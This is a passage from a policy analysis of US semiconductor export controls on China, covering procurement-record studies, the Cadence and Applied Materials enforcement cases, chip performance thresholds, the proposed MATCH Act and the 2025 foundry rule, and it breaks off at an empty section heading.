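| Flags that the order raises | Restricted orders | Honest orders | Share that is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular flag | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| That flag and a second one | 36 | 25 | 59% |
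| Those two and a third | 22 | 1 | 95% |

Real flags aren't independent. A new company is likely to have no website, no credit history and no previous orders for the innocent reason that it is new. Three flags of that kind may provide little more evidence than one. An address on a military campus would add much more, because the company being new doesn't explain it.

The answer also depends on how common restricted orders are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 orders were restricted, the same single flag would appear in 600 of those and 450 of the honest ones, so 57 per cent of flagged orders would be restricted. An exporter to Armenia in 2023 should have taken a red flag more seriously than an exporter to Portugal. But sellers rarely know that rate, and it can't be estimated from BIS's checks, because BIS chooses whom to visit partly on suspicion.

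### What Chinese purchase records show

Chinese military units publish some of their purchases, which gives researchers a rare view of the buyer's side. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 66,000 purchase records from 2020 from military units and state-owned defence companies. It found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, a category that included GPUs, FPGAs and custom processors. American companies had designed nearly all of the chips. According to CSET's summary of the paper, the researchers found no public orders by these buyers for high-end AI chips of Chinese design.

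Seven Chinese suppliers sold the chips, and none of them was on a US list of restricted users. CSET's researchers concluded that probably none of the 97 chips had needed a licence under the rules of the time. According to a press account that CSET reproduces, they also thought the American designers might not have known where their products were going. The study is therefore good evidence that military buyers could get American chips through ordinary suppliers, but it doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. The sample is also small, since 97 chips would fill about a dozen eight-processor servers, and it includes only purchases the military chose to publish.

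CSET returned to the subject after the United States restricted the most powerful chips. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, mainly to learn what the military wanted AI for. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) covered a wider set of requests from a three-year period, hundreds of which sought advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 processors for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Another unit wanted to rent computing time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia A100s or older V100s.

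McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't tell how many American chips the military uses. A request shows what a unit wanted and roughly what it thought someone could supply, but the unit may have had to settle for something else. Many of the documents also require Chinese technology.

WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, published a larger study in June. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traces 374 organisations, from military units to shell companies, using more than 3,800 procurement records. Costello concludes that the controls caused delays and shortages but did not stop the military from getting advanced chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that military units and academies asked for specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and that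 nearly half of these requests were for Nvidia's A100 or A800.

According to the same article, the records do not show whether controlled chips ever reached the military. Costello's conclusion therefore goes further than the records alone can support. Some of the 540 requests were also for chips that an ordinary supplier could lawfully import at the time. The A100 came under control only in October 2022, and the A800, which Nvidia designed to stay within that year's limits, in 2023.

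Nvidia dismissed the idea that the Chinese military relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and said China had plenty of its own chips. Nvidia wants to sell in China, so it has an interest in saying this. But the records don't refute the claim, because they cover requests and contracts and leave out most of what the military already owns.

C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips often made up a small part of large mixed contracts, and the resellers were often not authorised by Nvidia. C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through other Asian countries to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

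At least the contracts that C4ADS describes as awarded were actual purchases. But the records don't show when each chip entered China, and an A100 could have arrived lawfully before October 2022. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, but that doesn't prove military use. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and expects the true number to be much higher. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 American AI chips into China in 2024, though the range was very wide.

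| Study | Records | What the researchers counted | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2022 | 66,000 purchase records from 2020 | 97 AI chips in 24 contracts | Probably none of the chips needed a licence at the time |
| McFaul and Bresnick, 2026 | Thousands of military procurement documents over three years | Hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware | A request doesn't show a delivery |
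| Costello, 2026 | More than 3,800 procurement records | 374 organisations and 540 requests for specific models | No proof of delivery, and some requests came before the controls |
| C4ADS, 2026 | Contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 restricted chips | The buyers were universities and institutes, and the chips' date of import is unknown |

The records mostly identify the last seller in the chain. A Chinese company that bids on a notice naming both an army unit and an Nvidia processor has positive knowledge of the user. The EAR can apply to its sale even inside China, but BIS has little power over such a company. The records seldom name the company that sold it the chips, so they can't show what an exporter further up the chain knew.

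Sometimes the link is closer. In 2022, Sitonholy, a Chinese company then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, won a contract to supply data-processing accelerators to a military cyber unit. The US government restricted Sitonholy in 2024, and Nvidia says it has not done business with the company for several years. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* compared Nvidia's public list of partners with procurement records and found partners that had won contracts from restricted or military-linked buyers, though not every contract included Nvidia products. Nvidia could have made the same comparison. Failing to do so would be carelessness at most, which doesn't count as knowledge, but a company that has read such a report will find it harder to say it was unaware.

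### What proved the recent cases

If it is so hard to prove what a seller knew about how a product would be used, large penalties should mostly come from cases where the government didn't have to prove it. The main semiconductor cases of 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern, though the Cadence case is a partial exception.

Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which had been on the Entity List since February 2015. BIS counted 34 sales and 22 loans of design hardware, software and technology, worth $45.3 million in all. NUDT received them under the alias Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which it later used to give Cadence assurances. Cadence paid more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties, after each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other.

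The employees' messages provided much of the proof. On the day BIS listed the university, Cadence's export control officer told staff that sales to it would need a licence. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive." In 2019, an employee had a colleague recall a weekly email and resend it without a reference to the Chinese army.

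Cadence's database also listed CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist. 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus, where Cadence's engineers had installed hardware. Cadence's finance staff could find no website or credit history for CSCC.

BIS charged Cadence with having "reason to know, including awareness of a high probability" that the university was the real user, so the case depended on Cadence's knowledge of who its customer was. BIS had listed the university because of its supercomputers and did not have to prove what the university did with Cadence's software. Three of the 61 charges did not require knowledge. They concerned Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron, which were able to keep downloading software after BIS listed them.

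A knowledge-based rule did help to end the sales. Cadence's American lawyers discovered the connection in 2020, after changes to the military end-use rule led them to tighten their checks. Penalties don't measure this kind of effect, and other companies may have dropped customers for the same reason without anyone hearing about it.

The Applied Materials case depended on where the company had made its machines. In February 2026, Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252.5 million for 56 shipments or attempted shipments to SMIC. The machines were parts of ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. BIS had named SMIC in a notice letter in September 2020 and put it on the Entity List that December. Applied Materials then sent partly built machines from Massachusetts to South Korea, finished and tested them there, and shipped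 them to China without licences.

Applied Materials' trade staff believed that enough work in South Korea would turn the machines into foreign goods outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a test they had borrowed from customs law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that the EAR contains no such test and that nearly all the parts had come from the United States. Because the machines were still American and SMIC was on the Entity List, BIS didn't have to show that Applied Materials knew which chips SMIC would make with them, or even that the company knew it was breaking the law. The shipments were worth about $126 million, and BIS imposed the maximum legal penalty of twice that amount.

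Applied Materials' settlement was the second-largest penalty in BIS's history, after Seagate's, according to Supply Chain Dive. But the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own inquiries without taking action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). They gave no public reason, but a sincere mistake about the law would have made a criminal case difficult.

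In 2021 and 2022, the Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German company that designs and builds factories, arranged for local distributors to supply SMIC Beijing with 884 flowmeters, pressure gauges and similar items worth $2.85 million. None was on the Commerce Control List. The subsidiary knew the buyer and knew the items would go into a chip factory, but it didn't realise that American rules could cover a sale between companies inside China, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*.

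That ignorance was no defence, because SMIC Beijing was on the Entity List. The proof came largely from Exyte, which investigated the sales and reported them to BIS. Exyte paid a $1.5 million penalty in January 2026, when the maximum was more than $5 million, according to Mondaq (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke points out that this was still a substantial penalty for a case involving simple goods supplied by remote distributors. A company in a similar position might keep quiet, especially if it thinks BIS would never find out.

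Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) reports a smaller case, in which Coastal sold wafer-cleaning brushes and related products worth $400,088 to two listed SMIC companies, mostly through distributors. BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty but suspended at least part of it. Here too, BIS only had to show that the goods came under the EAR and went to a listed buyer without a licence.

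### The view that the standard is now strong

Some lawyers think this account understates what BIS can do. In spring 2024, BIS told the Senate subcommittee that it had never brought a case for a "knowing" violation based on awareness of a high probability. In December 2024, the subcommittee urged it to start bringing such cases, and about seven months later Cadence settled a case brought on that basis. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* argues that Cadence and one earlier settlement directly answer the criticism. BIS can now hold a company liable without proving that it actually knew where its goods were going.

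Carlson goes further and thinks the new approach will let BIS bring more cases, settle them faster and demand much larger penalties. Cadence employees in sales, engineering, finance and other departments each knew some of the damaging facts, and BIS could combine what they knew. The government did not allege that the compliance staff, a single officer for most of the period, knew those facts. The customers' written assurances did not protect Cadence either. A large exporter might reasonably conclude that it must search its own offices for warning signs.

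The export rules borrowed their definition of knowledge from the bribery law, which also offers a precedent for enforcement. In 2008, the German engineering company Siemens paid $800 million to American authorities, far more than the previous record under that law of $44 million. In the following years, prosecutors used the "high probability" standard more often, and many companies spent heavily on compliance. The Senate subcommittee hoped that a few large export cases would have the same effect.

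The Cadence case is a weak test of how broadly the knowledge standard applies. Cadence employees had been on the university's campus and had disguised the customer's name in emails, and the company admitted actual knowledge in the criminal case. BIS would probably have won under a much stricter definition of knowledge. A harder case would involve an unlisted buyer, a plausible civilian purpose, two or three red flags and no incriminating emails. None of these settlements resembles such a case, and the largest, with Applied Materials, required no proof of knowledge.

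It may be too early for such cases. Cadence, Applied Materials and Exyte each settled about three and a half to four years after their last violation. The end-use rule for supercomputers and advanced chip factories dates only from October 2022. At the same pace, a case about a sale in 2023 would become public in about 2027.

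## Can technical thresholds replace questions about use?

With an item-based control, a government only has to prove that a chip exceeds a published limit, or threshold, not what the seller knew about its use. A seller needs the same licence to send a powerful processor to a hospital in China as to a missile laboratory there.

In June 2022, CSET proposed export limits based on the technical features of AI chips, after finding American processors in Chinese military purchase records. Its researchers also considered a crackdown on the Chinese military's suppliers, but chips are hard to trace and there are many possible suppliers. The military also often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which can get American chips without counting as military users. An embargo on chips for China would avoid these problems, but the researchers thought it would alienate allies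 and endanger the American chip industry. They saw technical limits as a middle course that would need allied support to work.

Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted limits of this kind. It explained that China's military-civil fusion had weakened its existing controls on Americans' activities, which generally depended on knowledge.

### The 2022 test

The October 2022 entry covered a chip only if it reached two limits at once:

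- **Computing rate:** the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be 4,800 or more.
- **Transfer rate:** the chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting its working memory.

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Multiplying the number of operations by the bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale, so 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. The transfer rate matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

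Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both limits. It could perform 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links carried 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same computing rate but links of 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a version of the much faster H100 with links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The new entry covered neither the A800 nor the H800, because a chip below one limit could exceed the other by any amount. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

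The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that some chips not covered by the entry were nearly as good for training AI models as those it covered, and it rewrote the test in October 2023.

### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS dropped the transfer rate and kept the computing rate under a new name, total processing performance (TPP). Companies had complained that "operation" had no agreed meaning, so BIS now defined the measure by one calculation, the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Matrix multiplication consists of long series of these steps. The formula is:

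TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes a factor of 2 because chip makers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations in their data sheets. The exporter uses the highest speed the maker claims, at whichever precision gives the highest TPP.

The fastest standard version of the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. At 64 bits its TPP would be only about 4,300, but the rule uses the higher figure. Nvidia also advertises twice the 8-bit speed for "sparse" matrices, where the chip can skip some of the zeros, but BIS does not count that higher speed.

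Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

The 2023 entry covers any chip that meets the criteria in at least one row of this table. The "designed or marketed" test for data-centre chips also applies to chips with a TPP below 4,800.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
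|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

BIS has amended the entry several times since, but these still appear to be its main limits on computing. The H100's TPP and density are each more than three times the upper tier's thresholds.

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a designer cuts the H100 into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but only a quarter of the area, so the density is still 19.4 and all four are in the upper tier. Cutting it into ten would avoid the controls, since each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and the entry doesn't cover chips below 1,600. But the owner would then have to link ten times as many chips, which costs money and slows the exchange of data.

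Nvidia designed three more data-centre chips for China after the 2023 rule. The table shows how closely it fitted them to the limits.

| Chip | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Upper tier |
| H100 and H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside, with TPP just under 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Outside, with density just under 3.2 |
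| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Outside, with TPP just under 1,600 |

Designing a chip to fit the limits is legal. To some extent it also shows that the limits worked, because the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance, while the earlier H800 had all of it.

### What a limit settles

A customs officer who finds an H100 can read the model number and look up the data sheet. A laboratory can check that the chip matches its label, although it will measure a lower speed than the theoretical peak the law uses. A seller can't avoid the control by putting the chip inside a computer. One company asked BIS to exempt computers with a single restricted chip, and BIS refused because exporters could use the exemption to get around the rule.

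Even so, some products are hard to classify. A commenter pointed out that a programmable chip's computing rate depends on how its owner configures it. BIS considered publishing a manual on calculating such rates but decided to simplify the formula instead. The entry for computers also covers only general-purpose ones, so a DNA sequencer containing a powerful chip may fall outside it.

Exporters still have to ask about the buyer when they sell chips to countries other than China. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to dozens of these countries, partly because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS said it would usually approve sales to most of these countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. An exporter to the United Arab Emirates therefore has to find out who owns its customer, and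 it can't determine from a chip's TPP whether that customer will resell the chip.

### Slower chips, old limits and civilian buyers

A buyer who can't get fast chips can buy more slow ones. About seven H20s match the peak arithmetic of one H100. They need more electricity, space and links, but a government that wants a large AI cluster may accept this. TPP also understated the H20's performance. When an AI model generates an answer, the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. BIS closed this gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20.

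BIS also sets a threshold for whole systems in its definition of a supercomputer, but a seller can't measure a system that the buyer hasn't finished. One commenter warned BIS that a Chinese operator could start with an ordinary installation and quietly add parts from other suppliers until it passed the threshold. BIS therefore still needs a knowledge-based rule for ordinary processors.

Limits on speed also become outdated. In its 2023 text, BIS still referred exporters to section 744.17 for microprocessors that perform 5 billion calculations per second, a speed that any recent phone far exceeds. BIS does raise some limits, and in 2023 it was raising one for complete computers from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops (an older measure of speed).

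Deciding when to raise a limit is difficult. The TPP limit of 4,800 barely covered the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, while the B200 from 2024 has a TPP of about 36,000. If BIS leaves the limit alone, Chinese buyers fall further behind every year, but more ordinary products exceed it, as Nvidia's best gaming card already did in 2022. If BIS raises it, China can buy chips that were banned a few years earlier. The United States has relaxed its policy without changing the measure. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, yet the government has allowed some sales of it to China case by case, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A bill called the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

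Thresholds also bar civilian buyers. Whether this is a flaw depends on how easily computing power moves from civilian to military projects. If the Chinese military buys its AI systems from universities and private companies, as CSET found, a rule that exempts those suppliers won't do much to restrict the military. But most of what Chinese companies do with AI chips is unrelated to weapons, and those companies bear most of the burden.

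### Ordinary chips in weapons

No performance limit would have stopped most of the parts investigators found in Russian missiles. A chip that regulates voltage, for example, does no arithmetic, so its TPP is zero. One commenter told BIS that Chinese weapons also rely mainly on older, Chinese-made chips. BIS accepted that some do, but replied that advanced chips are critical for the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help design them.

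The Common High Priority List, which the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan drew up for Russia, identifies goods by customs code instead of performance. Nearly every country uses the same six-digit codes to classify imports and exports, so an exporter in Texas, a freight company in Turkey and a customs officer in Kazakhstan can recognise a listed product without testing it. By 2024 the list had 50 codes. The four in its top tier cover processors and controllers (8542.31), memory chips (8542.32), amplifiers (8542.33) and other integrated circuits (8542.39). The allies put these first because Russia needs them for precision weapons, makes few of its own and can buy them from only a limited number of manufacturers.

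The allies restrict direct sales of these goods to Russia whatever the buyer wants them for. For sales to other countries, the list mainly helps sellers and banks identify orders that need more scrutiny. BIS has recommended that exporters get written assurances from customers outside the allied countries, and the EU requires many exporters to include a ban on resale to Russia in their contracts. Trade statistics use the same codes, so investigators can easily see, for example, a sudden rise in exports of code 8542.31 to a small country near Russia.

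The codes are very broad, though. Code 8542.31 covers both a washing machine controller that costs less than a dollar and a processor that costs thousands. This hardly matters in a near-total embargo, where the allies want to stop both. It would matter a great deal for China, which imported about $385 billion worth of chips in 2024 and puts many of them into phones and appliances for the rest of the world. Even for Russia, the list moved much of the trade to resellers in other countries without ending it.

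### Limits on what a machine can do

Governments can set technical thresholds for chipmaking tools too. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute propose limits based on a lithography machine's wavelength, the size of its lens aperture, whether it uses immersion, and its overlay accuracy, which is how precisely it lines up one exposure with the next. They argue that BIS would then not have to prove what a buyer or seller intended. Buyers might import restricted components separately and assemble a machine at home. Fedasiuk and Torres accept this risk but think assembling a machine would be much harder than buying a complete one, and they would add controls on the most important components later.

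The Netherlands already uses overlay accuracy as a threshold for export controls. Its 2023 rule covered immersion machines that could align exposures to within 1.5 nanometres. ASML's NXT:1980i, which Chinese factories then rushed to buy, fell just outside that limit. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought the 1980i and the older 1970i under its own licensing.

China still imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview with Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank. The figure suggests that the Dutch government approved many of the sales.

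A threshold is less useful for immersion lithography machines than for chips. Nvidia can make one processor for China and a faster one for everyone else, but a limit on immersion machines low enough to stop production of 7-nanometre AI chips also blocks much of the equipment used to make 28-nanometre car chips. Fedasiuk and Torres say their limits would leave some older machines unrestricted, but they also want a countrywide presumption of denial, under which BIS would by default refuse exports of any advanced lithography machine to China. Sellers would no longer have to find out which factory makes which chips.

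### The MATCH Act

A bill before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would impose much of such a ban. A bipartisan group of senators introduced the Senate bill in April 2026. The version of the act for the annual defence bill covers every deep-ultraviolet immersion machine and singles out factories with ties to SMIC, Huawei and the large Chinese memory makers, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X that opposes the act.

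The United States would first negotiate with the countries that make the tools. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes a 150-day deadline, which the government could extend by up to 90 days. The Commerce Department would then have to restrict an ally's tools itself if the ally had still not adopted comparable rules, diplomatic options were exhausted, and further delay would materially harm national security. It could probably use the foreign direct product rule, since ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources from Cymer in California. The House version, which a committee approved 36 to 8, has a single 240-day deadline.

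As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last of the leaders' approvals needed to include it in the final defence bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland. Congress still has to pass that bill, as it has every year for more than half a century, and the president has to sign it. Earlier versions of the act would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened this to a requirement for American permission.

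If the bill becomes law in late December, the 150 days will run until late May 2027, and the extension could add another three months. At the rate of 2024 and 2025, Chinese factories could import about 60 more immersion machines in those 240 days.

The Dutch government wants to stop the bill, as its foreign minister said openly on a visit to Beijing in November. Amuse on X reports that the prime minister plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. Amuse argues that Trump can already put pressure on allies and that a fixed deadline would only limit what he can offer them. Amuse also recalls that in Trump's first term, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. After that, an export licence for an extreme-ultraviolet machine lapsed and the machine never went to China.

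Persuasion worked in that case, but it involved one machine that no Chinese factory yet had. Persuasion was slower with immersion machines. The three main toolmaking countries reached an informal agreement in January 2023, but Fedasiuk and Torres point out that the Netherlands did not extend its controls to more of the machines until September 2024. Chinese factories stockpiled in the meantime.

### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

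Supporters of a countrywide ban argue that lithography is the hardest part of chipmaking for China to copy. In the ChinaTalk interview, the co-host Aqib Zakaria estimated that China had Chinese-designed chips equivalent to about a million H100s and could rent almost the same amount of computing power abroad, while the United States had the equivalent of more than 30 million. Brown thinks that China could approach or match American AI chip production within a decade if it keeps importing immersion machines at the present rate. This projection looks far ahead, relies on uncertain numbers, and assumes that Chinese factories can also get enough memory and keep improving their processes.

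Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives reasons to doubt that technical thresholds can replace questions about use. Industry insiders estimate that older chipmaking machines yield about 40 per cent when making advanced chips, compared with the usual 80. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says of the Chinese chipmakers that "they are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. If Dai is right, more machines would give China more chips of roughly the current generation, but not better ones. Huawei could still use these chips because it wants large numbers.

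A ban on new machines would also work slowly because Chinese factories already have, by one estimate, at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The rule on servicing could therefore matter more in the first few years than the rule on sales. The servicing rule's effect now depends on how often the United States gives permission.

The toolmakers' main objection is the money they would lose. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 or so immersion machines China bought in 2024 were worth $5 billion to $7 billion, out of nearly $12 billion that ASML earned there that year. According to Zhang, China's share of ASML's sales fell to 29.1 per cent in 2025, and the company forecasts about 20 per cent for 2026, so ASML would lose a smaller part of its business than it would have two years ago. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend more on China. The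 companies say that Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps them ahead.

Nvidia has already been through something similar. In late 2023 it said that China and the other countries under the new chip limits had recently provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. It now tells investors to expect nothing from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. Nvidia kept growing because customers elsewhere wanted more AI chips than it could make. A toolmaker can't count on that kind of demand, since its sales rise and fall with a few large factories.

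The toolmakers' customers and chip buyers would also be harmed. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, and Hindustan Times warns that it could not expand this production without new machines. Supplies of older memory chips would tighten too, when prices are already high.

The companies also warn that a ban would help their Chinese rivals. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. The companies can cite this growth as evidence that controls pushed customers towards local suppliers. Supporters of the bill can reply that it happened even though ASML was still selling China most of its immersion machines.

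In 2023, BIS said it had aimed its listed controls at "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make. Immersion lithography still largely meets that sensible test, but many etching and deposition machines meet it less well.

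## Can the law presume knowledge unless the seller shows otherwise?

A technical limit determines whether a chip is restricted only if someone reliable knows how fast the chip is. Often nobody does, or the unknown fact is who will use it, so the law needs a default. An ordinary knowledge-based rule favours the sale by default, because BIS has to prove what the seller knew. A presumption reverses this by treating the fact that would restrict the sale as true unless the seller shows otherwise, so uncertainty counts against the seller.

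In the earlier example, a distributor could not resolve 129 flagged orders, 30 of them for a restricted use. If the law presumed knowledge, the distributor would need either good evidence about each order or a licence. The 30 restricted orders would probably stop, but the 99 legitimate ones would be delayed.

### The chip inside the machine

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) applied this idea to chipmaking tools, creating new foreign direct product rules to make it harder for certain countries and companies to produce advanced-node chips. Under these rules, a tool built in Malaysia or South Korea can need an American licence if it contains a chip made with American technology or equipment.

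Toolmakers often can't trace their chips that far. A toolmaker buys a control board from a supplier, which bought a voltage regulator from a distributor, which got it from a foundry that doesn't publish a list of its equipment. BIS added eight red flags with the new rules, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. Under the one that addresses this problem, a toolmaker should presume that the rules cover any tool of the relevant type that contains a chip. To clear the flag, the toolmaker would have to show that every chip inside came from a factory without American technology, and hardly any such factories exist.

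This presumption is nearly always right, so it harms few sellers, and it saves the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from taking machines apart. But it supplies only one of the missing facts. In January 2025 BIS extended the rules to some advanced factories that it had not listed by name. A toolmaker needs a licence for these factories only if it knows that the tool is going to one of them. The rules also exempt tools shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and several other allied countries, so the red flag matters little to Tokyo Electron or ASML when they ship from their home countries.

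### The foundry rule of January 2025

The foundry rule covers any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with transistors that are not flat. When a foundry or packager exports such a chip, BIS presumes that it belongs in the upper tier of AI processors and was designed or marketed for data centres. This is usually wrong, since most of these chips go into phones, laptops, cars and televisions, and BIS expected the companies involved to rebut the presumption for them.

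The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose this starting point because customers can lie. A designer that wants a foundry to make a forbidden processor can understate its speed. BIS feared this after TSMC's dies were found in a Huawei processor. It called the risk "not hypothetical" and pointed to persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. BIS decided that a foundry could no longer rely on the customer's word alone, and specified whose assurances it would accept.

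| Who vouches for the chip | What clears it | Why BIS accepts this |
|---|---|---|
| An approved designer | The designer's figures for computing performance | US agencies have vetted the company |
| An authorized designer | The designer's home country, and details that the foundry passes to BIS | The country shares US interests, and BIS can see the orders |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the embargoed countries | A transistor count below the limit | The foundry knows what is in the package |
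| An approved packager | A transistor count below the limit | US agencies have vetted the company |

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, and less obvious ones such as Boeing and the payments firm Block. An interagency committee decides who joins, considering a company's compliance record, its history of buying advanced chips and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed country can't join, because BIS thinks they would face pressure to give foundries false information. The first list of approved packagers had 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC.

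Authorized status was a temporary arrangement for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. The designer had to be headquartered in Taiwan or a partner country in group A:1 or A:5, and could not have a location or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. Under the 2025 timetable, from 13 April 2026 the designer also needed to have applied for approved status, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied.

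The foundry must report each quarter on the advanced chips it sells to authorized designers, giving product names and quantities. It also completes a vetting form for each designer, with questions on whether the business is legitimate, whether it appears on a government list, whether the final destination is a freight company and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. An answer that raises a concern is a red flag if the foundry can't explain it. BIS gave this work to foundries because few companies can make such chips, while many more design them.

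To use the transistor count, the foundry or packager estimates the number of transistors on each die in the usual way, from its area and density, and adds up the estimates for all the dies in the finished package. The total must be below 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, presumably because ordinary chips will keep gaining transistors.

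A 16-nanometre process fits roughly 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, so 30 billion would need a die of about 1,000 square millimetres. Standard lithography machines can't print a die larger than about 860 square millimetres, so a chip from this process could reach the 30-billion limit only if its package contained more than one die. A typical 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a single die of about 333 square millimetres would reach the limit.

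The later limits carry some risk. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card from 2023, has about 36 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. Its TPP is about 1,940 and its performance density about 6.6, which puts it in the upper tier. From 2029, a foundry could overcome the presumption for a similar chip by counting transistors. The chip would still need a licence for China because of its actual performance, but the foundry might not know what that is.

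### Two chips under the rule

Suppose TSMC makes two chips with a 3-nanometre process and packages both in Taiwan. One is a phone processor with 25 billion transistors, and the other is a processor for self-driving cars with 45 billion. Neither has high-bandwidth memory.

If a Chinese company designed the phone processor, that company could not be an approved or authorized designer. But under the 2025 rule TSMC could count the transistors, confirm that the total was below 30 billion, and ship the chip without treating it as an AI processor. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi launched such a chip in 2025, with 19 billion transistors. If the Chinese company instead had the dies packaged by a firm not on BIS's list, no one BIS trusted could confirm the final count, and the presumption would stand.

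The car processor has too many transistors to qualify under any of the limits, so whether TSMC can overcome the presumption depends on who designed the chip. A German start-up could be an authorized designer, and an American one could apply for approval, but neither option is open to a Chinese carmaker. Even if an independent laboratory found that the carmaker's chip performed well below BIS's limits, TSMC would have to treat it as a data-centre processor and apply for a licence. A company can overcome the presumption only in the ways BIS lists, and laboratory measurement is not one of them.

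### What changed on 19 November 2026

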